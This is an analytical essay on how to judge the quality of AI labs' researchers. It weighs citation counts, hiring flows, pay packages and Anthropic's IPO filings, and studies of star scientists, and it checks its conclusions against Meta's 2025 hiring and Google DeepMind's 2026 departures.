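Analysts often use citations to judge how good a lab's researchers are. The counts are easy to collect, and a widely cited researcher has probably had useful ideas. But a lab's average can be very different from its typical researcher's count. According to a 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), OpenAI's o1 had 265 authors, who averaged 4,403 citations each but had a median of only 338. A few widely cited people pull the average up to 13 times the median.

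An analyst therefore has to compare averages with averages and medians with medians. The Hoover Institution update gives a median of 681 citations for all of DeepSeek's authors but an average of 4,108 for the 80 who have had an American affiliation. The gap between these two figures greatly exaggerates the advantage of those 80, though they may well be the most accomplished group.

The date of a citation count matters too. The median for DeepSeek's authors was 249 in 2025, below the median for o1's authors, and rose to 681 a year later. Comparing the newer DeepSeek median with the older OpenAI one would make DeepSeek's typical researcher look twice as accomplished as OpenAI's.

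Citation counts for DeepSeek's researchers almost tripled in a year because the update added authors from two more papers and other researchers quickly began citing DeepSeek's 2025 work, not because talent rose to match. Citation databases usually give every author full credit for a paper. If 200 people sign a paper that is cited 400 times, each of them gains 400 citations, including anyone who contributed very little. The higher counts also partly reflect the success of DeepSeek's models, so an analyst who treats them as separate evidence of talent counts that success twice.

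At labs that publish little, citations mostly measure what researchers did before they arrived. Suppose two researchers each had 3,000 citations in 2022. One stayed at a university, kept publishing and reached 8,000 by 2026. The other joined Anthropic and developed a valuable training method that the company kept secret, but still reached 5,000 because people went on citing the older papers. Ranking them by citations would put the university researcher well ahead and give the other no credit for the secret method. Someone who has worked only at a closed lab may have hardly any citations.

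Even open work takes time to attract citations, so a paper from the past few months barely affects a researcher's total. Citation counts can help an analyst assess the people a lab recruited from open research several years ago, but they are nearly useless for judging which of its researchers have done the best work since then.

### Why departures are hard to interpret

Online profiles change only when people update them. A researcher who leaves DeepMind and spends six months on garden leave may still appear to work there. Very high ratios of hires to departures are especially sensitive to such delays. A lab with 220 hires and ten known departures has a ratio of 22, but if another five people have left without updating their profiles, the true ratio is about 15.

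Secrecy causes similar errors. People on sensitive projects may use a vague job title or have no profile at all, so an analyst may have the fewest records for the team that matters most. Nolan notes that Zeki may undercount staff because it relies on public information. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so it may miss senior researchers who now run teams and who may know more of a lab's methods than anyone else there.

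A wave of departures can also have financial causes. Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale or goes public. Suppose 30 researchers would have left a lab over six quarters, five per quarter, but they all wait for a share sale. All 30 then leave in the quarter after the sale, and the lab appears to be in crisis although it has lost only people who were leaving anyway.

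The same incentive keeps departures unusually low before a share sale. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that one reason for the recent exits was the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Such shares also give existing employees a reason to stay, so part of Anthropic's high ratio may come from people waiting to sell.

Researchers also move to get more compute. Fortune (2026) suggested that this was one reason, along with pay, why prominent staff left Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. If labs with more chips attract more researchers, hiring data partly measure compute. An analyst who adds a bonus for talent to an estimate based on compute share may then count the same advantage twice.

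Some people may leave because a lab becomes more secretive. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's talent flows worsened as the lab tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. If they are right, the rules lowered DeepMind's ratio while keeping more of its methods unpublished, though the researchers who left already knew some of those methods.

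## Reading pay offers and team purchases

In hiring records, a famous researcher and a recent graduate each count as one person, although a lab may pay the famous researcher a hundred times as much. Pay can therefore help measure how good a lab's people are, but it also depends on who is bidding for them, and especially on how much compute the bidders have.

### The reported figures

The best-known offers come from Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Altman had an obvious reason to make a rival's offers sound extravagant and unsuccessful. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that sums like that were for a few senior roles and weren't simply signing bonuses.

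The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts it at up to $1.5 billion, assuming top bonuses and a strong rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch refused it, joined Meta some months later for undisclosed pay, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions an unnamed researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. This is almost certainly Tulloch, and the article seems to describe the offer he refused as the one he accepted.

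Companies have also paid for whole teams, usually by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its leaders instead of buying the company. The table gives the prices that companies or the press reported for four such deals.

| Deal | Reported price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI, 2024 | $650 million | A licence, two founders and most of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion | A licence, both founders and part of the research team |
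| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company, its chief executive and a few staff |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | A licence, the chief executive and part of the research team |

Google made the Character.AI deal largely to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, who had left Google in 2021. About 30 people moved with the deal, so the price comes to $90 million each. That figure overstates what Google paid for staff, because much of the money went to Character.AI's investors, who would otherwise have owned a company without its founders. The Scale AI price is an even worse measure of what Meta paid for staff, because Meta also got almost half of a business with customers and revenue.

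Unlike a data centre, a researcher can leave the company that buys the team. Nolan reports that Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, points out that athletes often sign long contracts, while AI researchers can leave for a rival at any time.

### Pay data in stock-market filings

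Anthropic had to publish its staff costs before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The costs were $1.7 billion for July to September. Kabir calculates that this is $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, adds that $1.1 billion of the total was shares. The rest, roughly $450,000 a year per employee, covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

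These averages cover all 5,300 employees, including lawyers and sales staff, so they don't show what a researcher earns. They are probably a little low, because they divide the quarter's costs by the number of staff at the end of the quarter. Anthropic's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If the growth was steady, the company had about 4,750 employees on average during the quarter, and each cost nearly $120,000 a month.

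The filing also gives the number of shares that employees hold through options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to staff who stay long enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values these holdings at the $83 listing price, for an average of $43.9 million per employee. That is about 34 times the yearly staff cost, partly because the holdings built up over several years and partly because accountants normally record a share award at its value on the day it is granted. The options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so the listing price was 28 times what employees would pay per share.

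Most of that gain comes from Anthropic's growth after it hired people, so it is weak evidence of how highly the company rated them at the time. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. An engineer who joined in 2021 may well be richer than a much better one who joined in 2026.

The filing is more useful for judging how hard it is to hire employees away. According to EconoTimes, employees had not yet earned any of the 1.03 billion restricted stock units. At $83 each, the units are worth $85 billion, or $16 million per employee, and employees who leave early would normally lose them. A rival's offer of $16 million to the average employee would therefore only replace what they would give up.

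Some benefits don't appear in the staff total. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. That is more than the $1.7 billion total for staff, so Anthropic must count it separately. The programme could attract someone who wants to give away a fortune, even though it isn't pay.

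OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reports that in June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing. Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date.

### How compute raises the price of a researcher

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on compute and a new researcher makes that compute 1% more productive. The lab now gets results that would otherwise have cost another $200 million a year, so it could pay the researcher $100 million a year and still come out ahead. At a lab that spends $1 billion, the same researcher's 1% improvement would be worth $10 million a year.

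A budget of $20 billion is realistic, since Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion for one quarter, or nearly $40 billion a year at that rate. The 1% is harder to check. Suppose a lab with 500 researchers triples its efficiency in a year, the rate RAND reports for the field, and does so entirely through its own discoveries. Each researcher then contributes about 0.22% on average (3<sup>1/500</sup> ≈ 1.0022), so someone five times as productive as average contributes about 1%.

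By the same arithmetic, an average researcher would be worth $44 million a year to the lab, far more than labs seem to pay. One reason is that labs get many of their improvements from published work and rivals. Another is that the 501st researcher adds less than the average of the first 500, because they all share the same chips for experiments. And if the lab would have found the same improvement six months later, a $200 million gain is worth only $100 million.

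The amount a lab has to pay also differs from the amount it could afford. Suppose three labs with compute budgets of $20 billion, $15 billion and $2 billion want a researcher who would make any of them 1% more productive. The researcher is worth $200 million, $150 million and $20 million to them respectively, so the richest lab wins by offering slightly more than $150 million. If the second lab drops out, slightly more than $20 million is enough, so the price falls by almost 90% even though the researcher's skill hasn't changed.

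Sequoia argues that talent has become the bottleneck now that compute is more abundant, and takes the huge pay packages as a sign of this. That may be right, but the packages would also have grown if researchers were as scarce as before and each had more chips to work with. Researchers also increasingly work with AI agents, and one who directs more agents can be worth more without becoming any better at research. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, notes that in April 2026 Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at list prices, overtook its monthly staff costs excluding shares. The comparison is notional because Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own model.

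Pay and compute share are therefore not independent signals. If a lab has three times a rival's compute and pays its researchers three times as much, an analyst may be seeing one advantage rather than two. The higher pay doesn't prove that the richer lab hired better people, though it may have.

Dividing pay by the compute budget removes some of the overlap. If one lab spends $20 billion on compute and pays its top researchers $20 million each, while another spends $5 billion and pays $10 million, the first pays twice as much in dollars but half as much relative to its compute. The second lab may be hiring unusually good people, or it may have to pay extra because fewer people want to work there.

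Pay does not closely track compute spending over short periods. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports staff costs of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year, or about $1.58 billion a quarter. In the third quarter, staff costs were only 8% above that average, while Anthropic's total operating expenses rose 65% from the second quarter, largely because of compute.

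Pay for junior staff also varies less than compute does. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The gap doesn't show that juniors at the American labs are twice as skilled, because DeepSeek mostly has to match other Chinese employers, and many of its researchers have never worked or studied abroad.

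### Other reasons for a high price

A lab may pay a researcher more than the value they would add there, to weaken a competitor. If a researcher would add $50 million of value at the new lab and their departure would cost the old lab $100 million, an offer of $80 million can make sense if the new lab cares mainly about its relative position. The offer then partly reflects what the researcher was worth to the old lab.

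The buyer may also want what the researcher knows about a rival's methods. A method that makes a $20 billion annual compute budget 20% more productive, four months before the lab would have found it, is worth about $1.3 billion (0.2 × $20 billion × 1/3). This is far more than nearly all reported offers, so either few recruits bring such a method or trade-secret law stops labs from openly paying for one. The timing of payments is weak evidence of what the buyer wants. A secret loses value as rivals rediscover it, so a lab that wants one has reason to pay immediately, while a lab that wants years of future work would rather spread the payments out. But a large upfront payment may only replace shares the researcher gave up.

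Bidding also favours the most optimistic lab. Suppose five labs estimate the value of a researcher who is worth $50 million to each of them, and their guesses are $20, $40, $50, $60 and $80 million. The guesses are right on average, but the lab that guessed $80 million wins and has to pay at least $60 million, which is at least $10 million too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is probably stronger when labs are spending investors' money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). News coverage adds another bias, since reporters hear about the biggest offers and have little reason to write about ordinary ones.

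Unlisted shares make offers especially hard to compare. A researcher offered $10 million in cash by one lab and $5 million in unlisted shares by another may reasonably take the shares if they expect the price to triple. An analyst who compares the stated values would conclude that the second lab hired a cheaper researcher.

### What refusals reveal

Suppose a researcher at a private lab is due to earn $30 million in shares over the next four years and refuses $100 million from a competitor over the same period. Either they expect the shares to more than triple in value, or they have other reasons to stay that are worth a great deal of money to them. Researchers know more than investors about how the next model is going, so several refusals at one lab are some evidence that its prospects are better than they look from outside.

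Accepted offers can be informative in the same way. DeepMind staff told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft were making cash-heavy offers. Someone who turned down such an offer to take Anthropic's unlisted shares was betting on Anthropic.

Refusals are stronger evidence when the current employer doesn't raise its own offer. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic wouldn't match Meta's offers person by person, since an equally skilled colleague might have received none. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that Anthropic applies a similar principle of equal pay to its seven co-founders. At a lab with such a policy, modest pay for a star researcher doesn't mean the lab thinks little of them.

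But people also turn down money for reasons unrelated to who is ahead. In September 2026, ten weeks before the listing, an Anthropic researcher resigned out of fear that the company and its rivals were racing to build something nobody could control. A refusal also may not last, as Tulloch's didn't. Altman's version is even harder to test because he didn't name his best people. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers within weeks of his remark.

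### What to record for each offer

Two offers can look similar in a headline but differ in almost every detail an analyst needs. The table shows Meta's two offers.

| | Offers to OpenAI staff, 2025 | Offer to Tulloch, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100 million each | Up to $1.5 billion |
| Cash or shares | A signing bonus, according to Altman; Bosworth disputed this | Depended on bonuses and Meta's share price |
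| Vesting (when the money is earned) | Unknown | Reportedly at least six years |
| Who reported it | The head of a rival lab | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources |
| Accepted? | Not by OpenAI's best people, Altman said | No; he joined later on unknown terms |

Spread over six years, the offer to Tulloch comes to at most $250 million a year, or 1.25% of a $20 billion compute budget. That is still enormous, but much closer to the earlier calculation than the headline figure is. Nobody outside Meta knows what he would have earned in an ordinary year.

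For shares, the analyst should also record the date and the price used. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a listing price of $70 to $78. The company set the price at $83 the next day, and the shares reached $115.10 on their first day of trading. The value of a million-share award rose from about $74 million to $115 million in two days. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, so they couldn't yet turn most of that value into cash.

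## Weighing a few exceptional researchers

Enormous pay offers make the most sense if a few researchers produce far more than their colleagues. People who study science have often found that output is heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme cases account for a large part of the total. If frontier labs follow the same pattern, a lab with 500 researchers might owe most of its lead in methods to five of them, and its headcount would be a poor guide to its strength.

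### Counts of scientists' papers

The best-known early count is Alfred Lotka's, from 1926. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the book *The Science of Science*, Lotka took 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916 and found that a small fraction of them had written most of the papers. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, gives Lotka's rule that the number of authors with *n* papers is about 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> of the number with one. For every 100 chemists with a single paper, there were about 25 with two and one with ten. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... sums to about 1.64, so roughly 60% of authors should have just one paper, which is about what Lotka found.

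In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, published a study of the publication records of staff at national laboratories such as Los Alamos. He found that output followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution also has a long tail, though a thinner one than Lotka's rule implies.

Shockley explained the tail by listing eight hurdles between a researcher and a published paper, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it and knowing when to stop and write. A researcher's output is proportional to the chance of clearing all eight, which is the product of the separate chances, so modest differences in ability can produce large differences in output. Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the hurdles, and equally good at the rest, will publish eight times as much.

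*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) tested whether a bell curve or a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail, better fitted each of 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, it counted papers in the top five journals of each of 54 fields from January 2000 to June 2009. The Pareto distribution fitted better in every field. In agriculture, a bell curve predicted that about 35 people would have ten or more papers, but 460 did. The Pareto distribution also fitted better for all 42 groups of entertainers and 31 of the 42 groups of politicians.

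These results are strong evidence against the bell curve. But O'Boyle and Aguinis compared it only with a Pareto distribution, so they didn't show that a Pareto fits better than Shockley's lognormal, which can imply a much smaller role for the very best people.

### Whether the pattern comes from the counting

*On the Distribution of Job Performance*, a reply to O'Boyle and Aguinis, argues that their extreme results may come from the measures they used. It lists seven conditions a measure should meet before anyone draws conclusions about performance. One is that it should combine several kinds of behaviour, but a count of papers in five journals covers only part of a researcher's job.

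O'Boyle and Aguinis also counted only people who had published in those journals at least once, which can create a long tail by itself. Height, for example, roughly follows a bell curve, but among people taller than two metres, most are just over two metres and a few are much taller.

A high bar also exaggerates differences between researchers. Suppose the quality of each researcher's papers follows a bell curve, and a journal accepts only papers at least three standard deviations better than the average researcher's typical paper. A researcher whose typical paper is one standard deviation better than average will get into that journal 17 times as often as the average researcher (with 2.28% of papers instead of 0.135%). Counting only the best work may be right for AI, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain in efficiency to two innovations. If only breakthroughs matter,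 a researcher whose typical work is slightly better may be many times as valuable.

Luck is harder to allow for. Suppose a lab has 500 equally good researchers, each with a 2% chance of making a breakthrough in a given year. About ten will make one, so 2% of the staff will have produced all the breakthroughs. The following year it will probably be ten different people. On average, only 0.2 people would succeed in both years, so three or four repeat successes would be decent evidence of a real difference in ability. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the same people succeed repeatedly, which one famous discovery can't establish.

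The way people divide credit can matter even more. *Productivity of a Scientist* cites a study of more than 15 million scientists, of whom fewer than 1% published every year from 1996 to 2011. That small group accounted for 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. If each of the group's papers had five authors, only one of whom belonged to the group, dividing credit equally would cut its share of papers from 41.7% to about 8%.

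### The top 1 percent's share

The Pareto distribution makes it possible to calculate how much a few people contribute. The fraction of people who produce more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *m* is the lowest output and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the tail thins out. To be in the top fraction *p*, a person has to produce at least *m* × *p*<sup>−1/*a*</sup>. The average output above any threshold is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the threshold, provided *a* is greater than 1, so the top group's average is *p*<sup>−1/*a*</sup> times the average for everyone. Multiplying by the size of the group gives its share of the total:

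*p*<sup>1 − 1/*a*</sup>

| Exponent *a* | Share produced by the top 1% | Share produced by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

Suppose the five best researchers leave a lab of 500, and nobody takes over their work. If *a* is 2, the lab loses 10% of its output, and a year's worth of progress takes 13 months, which is a minor delay. If *a* is 1.2, the lab loses 46%, and the same progress takes 22 months, which could end its lead.

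Nobody has measured *a* for a frontier lab, and the estimate would be rough even with a lab's full cooperation. If an outsider could somehow value the work of 36 researchers and estimated *a* at 1.5, the standard error would be about 0.25 (1.5 / √36). The 95% range would run from about 1 to 2, so the top 1% might produce anywhere from a tenth of the total to nearly all of it.

Borrowing a figure from other fields is risky, partly because people define the exponent differently. Lotka's exponent of 2 describes how many authors have exactly *n* papers, while *a* describes how many have more than a given number, so his 2 corresponds to an *a* of about 1. At that value, the formula attributes all the papers to the top 1%, which is impossible. In practice, the top 1%'s share depends on how many papers the most prolific author wrote. If Lotka's rule holds up to a maximum of 100 papers, the top 1%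 write about 19% of the total. If it holds up to 1,000, which the mathematician Paul Erdős exceeded with 1,475, they write 38%.

Loose wording also makes some estimates ambiguous. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of the research, mentions the common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations than the other 90%. If this compares the two groups' totals, the top 10% get about 83% of all citations. If it compares averages per person, they get 36%. Under a Pareto distribution, the top 1%'s share is the square of the top 10%'s, so the top 1% would get 69% of citations on the first reading and 13% on the second. 80,000 Hours thinks that differences between people can be very important but that people often oversell them.

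The closest thing to data on frontier researchers is probably Stanford HAI's citation figures for the researchers credited on OpenAI's o1. Their average citation count was 13 times the median. A lognormal distribution with that ratio gives the top 1% about 48% of the citations, and a Pareto distribution gives them about 83%. These shares measure fame from earlier work more than contributions to o1.

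### When a star scientist dies

Another way to find out how much a star researcher matters is to see what happens without them. Scientists usually leave a job for reasons connected with their work, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They followed the stars' co-authors at American medical schools and compared them with similar co-authors of stars who hadn't died.

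The co-authors' output fell by 5–8%, with papers in widely cited journals counted more heavily. The loss built up over three or four years, and their output never recovered. The average star had 47 such co-authors, so their combined loss equalled the whole output of about two to four of them, on top of the loss of the star's own work.

Azoulay and colleagues then examined what the co-authors had lost. Those whose topics were closest to the star's did worst, with a fall of 12.2%. Co-authors of the most heavily cited stars also suffered more. But losing a star who had close ties to the main funding agency, or who worked at the same institution, did no extra harm. They concluded that the stars had mattered mainly as a source of ideas, although they couldn't rule out some other kinds of influence, such as a star's pull with journal editors.

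An AI lab's researchers work on closely related topics, so the 12.2% figure may be the better guide. If everyone at a lab lost that much output, a year's progress would take nearly 14 months. That slowdown would be noticeable but far short of the collapse that an *a* of 1.2 would suggest, though the estimate leaves out the star's own work.

The effect may also come too slowly to matter much for a lead measured in months. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the effect took years because co-authors could keep using the star's last insights and because grants typically last three to five years. AI projects are shorter, so the loss might affect a lab sooner.

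### Losing scientists compared with losing buildings

The closest test of whether people or equipment matter more to research is *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016), which compared German universities that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with those that lost facilities to Allied bombing. Neither loss was a response to poor research, so the loss probably caused any later fall in output.

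Losing 10% of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of the facilities reduced it by only 0.05, and output later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

Waldinger's result is weaker evidence against judging AI labs by their chips than it first appears, because a lab in Nazi-era Germany used far less equipment than a frontier AI lab does, and much of it was easy to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) note in *The returns to physical capital* that the result fits generic equipment, which a university can readily buy. AI chips are also a standard product, but a lab might wait a long time for another 100,000 of them, so losing that many could do lasting damage.

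Labs may also find it easier to replace people than German universities did. The dismissals drove many scientists out of the country, while a frontier lab can recruit from its rivals. Google DeepMind was still hiring two people for each one who left, according to Zeki's latest figures. Waldinger's results support the general idea that people are hard to replace, but his four-to-one ratio shouldn't be applied to a lab's researchers and chips.

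### Stars who change firms

AI researchers who leave a lab usually join another one, so it matters how much of their ability goes with them. Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it With Them?*, studied this among star analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts who changed employers did worse immediately and were still doing worse at least five years later. Groysberg (2011) contrasts this with the popular belief that stars can easily take their talents anywhere.

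Performance fell most for analysts who joined weaker firms or moved without teammates. In a later version of *Can They Take It With Them?*, those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years, and those who joined better firms or moved with colleagues showed no significant decline.

Some of the stars would probably have declined even without moving, because firms like to hire people who have just had an unusually good year. But a decline after a lucky year should have happened wherever they went, so it can't easily explain why the type of move mattered. Banks may also have competed hardest for the analysts most likely to keep doing well, which would make moves to better firms look more successful than they were.

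If AI researchers are like the analysts Groysberg studied, a star who joins a start-up alone will contribute less than their record suggests, while one who brings a team to a well-equipped lab may perform as well as before. The old lab could be worse off in both cases. Groysberg's research followed the analysts who moved, so it doesn't measure how their former colleagues performed afterward.

### How well these results fit AI labs

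None of these studies covers researchers at frontier labs. O'Boyle and Aguinis included 3,597 computer scientists but counted journal papers, and computer scientists mostly publish at conferences. This can be a serious mistake. A 2017 ranking of computer science departments also relied on journals, and an association of computing researchers called it "nonsense".

Frontier models also have too many authors for outsiders to tell who contributed most. DeepSeek's September 2026 paper lists about 465 people under research and engineering. The list would look the same whether they all contributed equally, at about 0.2% each, or one person supplied half of what made the model good, more than 200 times an equal share. *Productivity of a Scientist* adds that lab technicians in some fields are named on hundreds of papers without being the intellectual owners of the work.

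When people can't see who did what, they tend to credit the names they know and can overlook someone else's contribution completely. Nautilus' *The problem with scientific credit* describes the case of Douglas Prasher, the first scientist to clone GFP, a glowing jellyfish protein that biologists now use to track other proteins inside cells. Three other scientists won the 2008 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on GFP, while Prasher was driving a courtesy van for a car dealership. An analyst who used prizes to identify the field's top researchers would have missed him.

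A lab's equipment can make its researchers look better too. Suppose one in ten of a researcher's ideas works. A lab with enough chips to test 50 ideas a year will get five successes a year, while a lab that can test only five will get one every two years. The researcher will look ten times as productive at the richer lab without being any more talented. Azoulay and colleagues warned that their own findings might not apply in fields that rely more heavily on capital equipment.

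Working in a team changes Shockley's argument as well. His researcher was eight times as productive because one person had to clear all three hurdles and was twice as good at each. In a large lab, colleagues might decide when to stop an experiment and make sure that the work gets finished. With those two hurdles taken over, the star's advantage would fall to twofold. But a lab can also assign its best person to each hurdle, so a star who is exceptional at only one thing may be worth more there than at a university.

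### Ideas, direction and recruitment

An exceptional researcher can help a lab by having ideas, choosing what everyone else works on, or attracting other good people. The effect of losing the researcher depends on which of these they did.

When a researcher with good ideas leaves, the lab keeps the methods they invented but loses their future ideas. The lab in the earlier example had three unshared methods at a time, which made it 1.7 times as efficient as its rivals. If one person made a third of its discoveries, the number of unshared methods would fall to two over the six months after that person left, and the lab's advantage would fall to 1.4 times. The evidence from star scientists' deaths is most relevant here, because the damage was greatest among people working on the same topics.

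A research leader who chooses the lab's direction can matter without inventing anything. Suppose a lab can pursue only one of five approaches at full scale, and only one will work. A leader who picks the right one 40% of the time makes the lab twice as likely to succeed as choosing at random would. This skill doesn't appear in a count of papers, and Zeki's figures leave out managers. Azoulay and colleagues found that stars' ties to research funding made little difference, but those scientists had only some influence over who got grants. A lab's research leader may decide how to use most of its compute.

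Good judgement about direction is also the hardest kind of talent to verify. A lab makes few such decisions, and a leader who chose at random would still be right twice in a row 4% of the time. After the leader leaves, the lab may do well for another year by continuing with the leader's approach.

Outsiders can observe recruitment more easily, because colleagues who follow a star also change employers. If five people follow, the old lab loses six researchers and the new one gains a group that already works well together. In Groysberg's research, this was the kind of move that didn't hurt performance. The counts of arrivals and departures already include those five people, so any added allowance for the star's ability to attract others should exclude them.

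## Checking the estimate against labs that gained or lost researchers

Recent staff changes at AI labs are a rough test of how much researchers matter, but a more direct one than studies of biologists or bank analysts. If people and their secrets decide who leads, a lab that hires a strong team should rise relative to rivals with similar compute, and a lab that loses one should fall. If compute decides, these changes should have little effect. If methods spread quickly, a well-funded lab should be able to make up for losing a team, or for a rival hiring one, within months.

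Most of the scores below come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on all the major models. It revises the index from time to time, so scores from different dates often can't be compared. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 when it came out in early September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page now lists it at 37. An analyst who missed the revision would compare the 62 with the 53 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at the end of September, and wrongly put Meta's model well ahead.

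### Meta after its hiring in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs. Alexandr Wang, who joined through the Scale AI deal, took charge of the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By the end of the year it was using about 1 million H100-equivalents, ranking fourth among the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates.

Meta's previous flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, scored only 18 on the index when it came out in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted boosting Llama 4's results on some benchmarks with specialised versions it never released, which is a good reason to rely on outside testers for the newer models.

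The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and scored 52. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although it did less well on tasks where a model works by itself. Meta had released three updates by September. Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October and scored 56. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) put it three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Five weeks later, OpenAI took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra.

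Meta went from far behind to very nearly first in about 15 months. This is the best recent evidence that buying researchers works, but Meta was also buying compute at the time. It trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Its planned capital spending for 2026 is $145 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). In April, Meta ranked fourth in compute and fourth on the index, which is the place its compute would predict.

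Meta itself gives more credit to methods. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, including model design, optimisation and the choice of data. Its engineers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to the results, and calculated that the new recipe would need less than a tenth of Llama 4 Maverick's training compute to match that model. The rebuild began around July 2025, just as the new researchers were arriving.

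A tenfold gain in the year between the two models is about what Epoch AI's best guess implies for the whole field. If RAND's figure of threefold a year is closer to the truth, Meta improved about 3.3 times as much as an average lab would have. Meta could have done even that without other labs' secrets. Llama 4 may have been unusually inefficient for its time, in which case part of the gain came from fixing Meta's own mistakes. The large jump in index scores also came partly from making Muse Spark a reasoning model, which Maverick wasn't, and every leading lab knew how to do that by 2026.

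Meta also began its hiring spree because Llama 4 had disappointed. Labs that have just had an unusually bad result tend to do better next time, whatever they change. Google made a comparable recovery in September 2026 while it was losing famous researchers, so a big jump alone isn't evidence of good hiring.

On balance, Meta's recovery moderately favours the view that people matter over the view that only compute matters. It fits the third view just as well, because hiring from rivals is one of the main ways methods spread.

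### Google DeepMind's losses in 2026

Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. In August, Nolan reports, chief scientist Jeff Dean left after 27 years with Google to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The same afternoon, Demis Hassabis announced that he would hand day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

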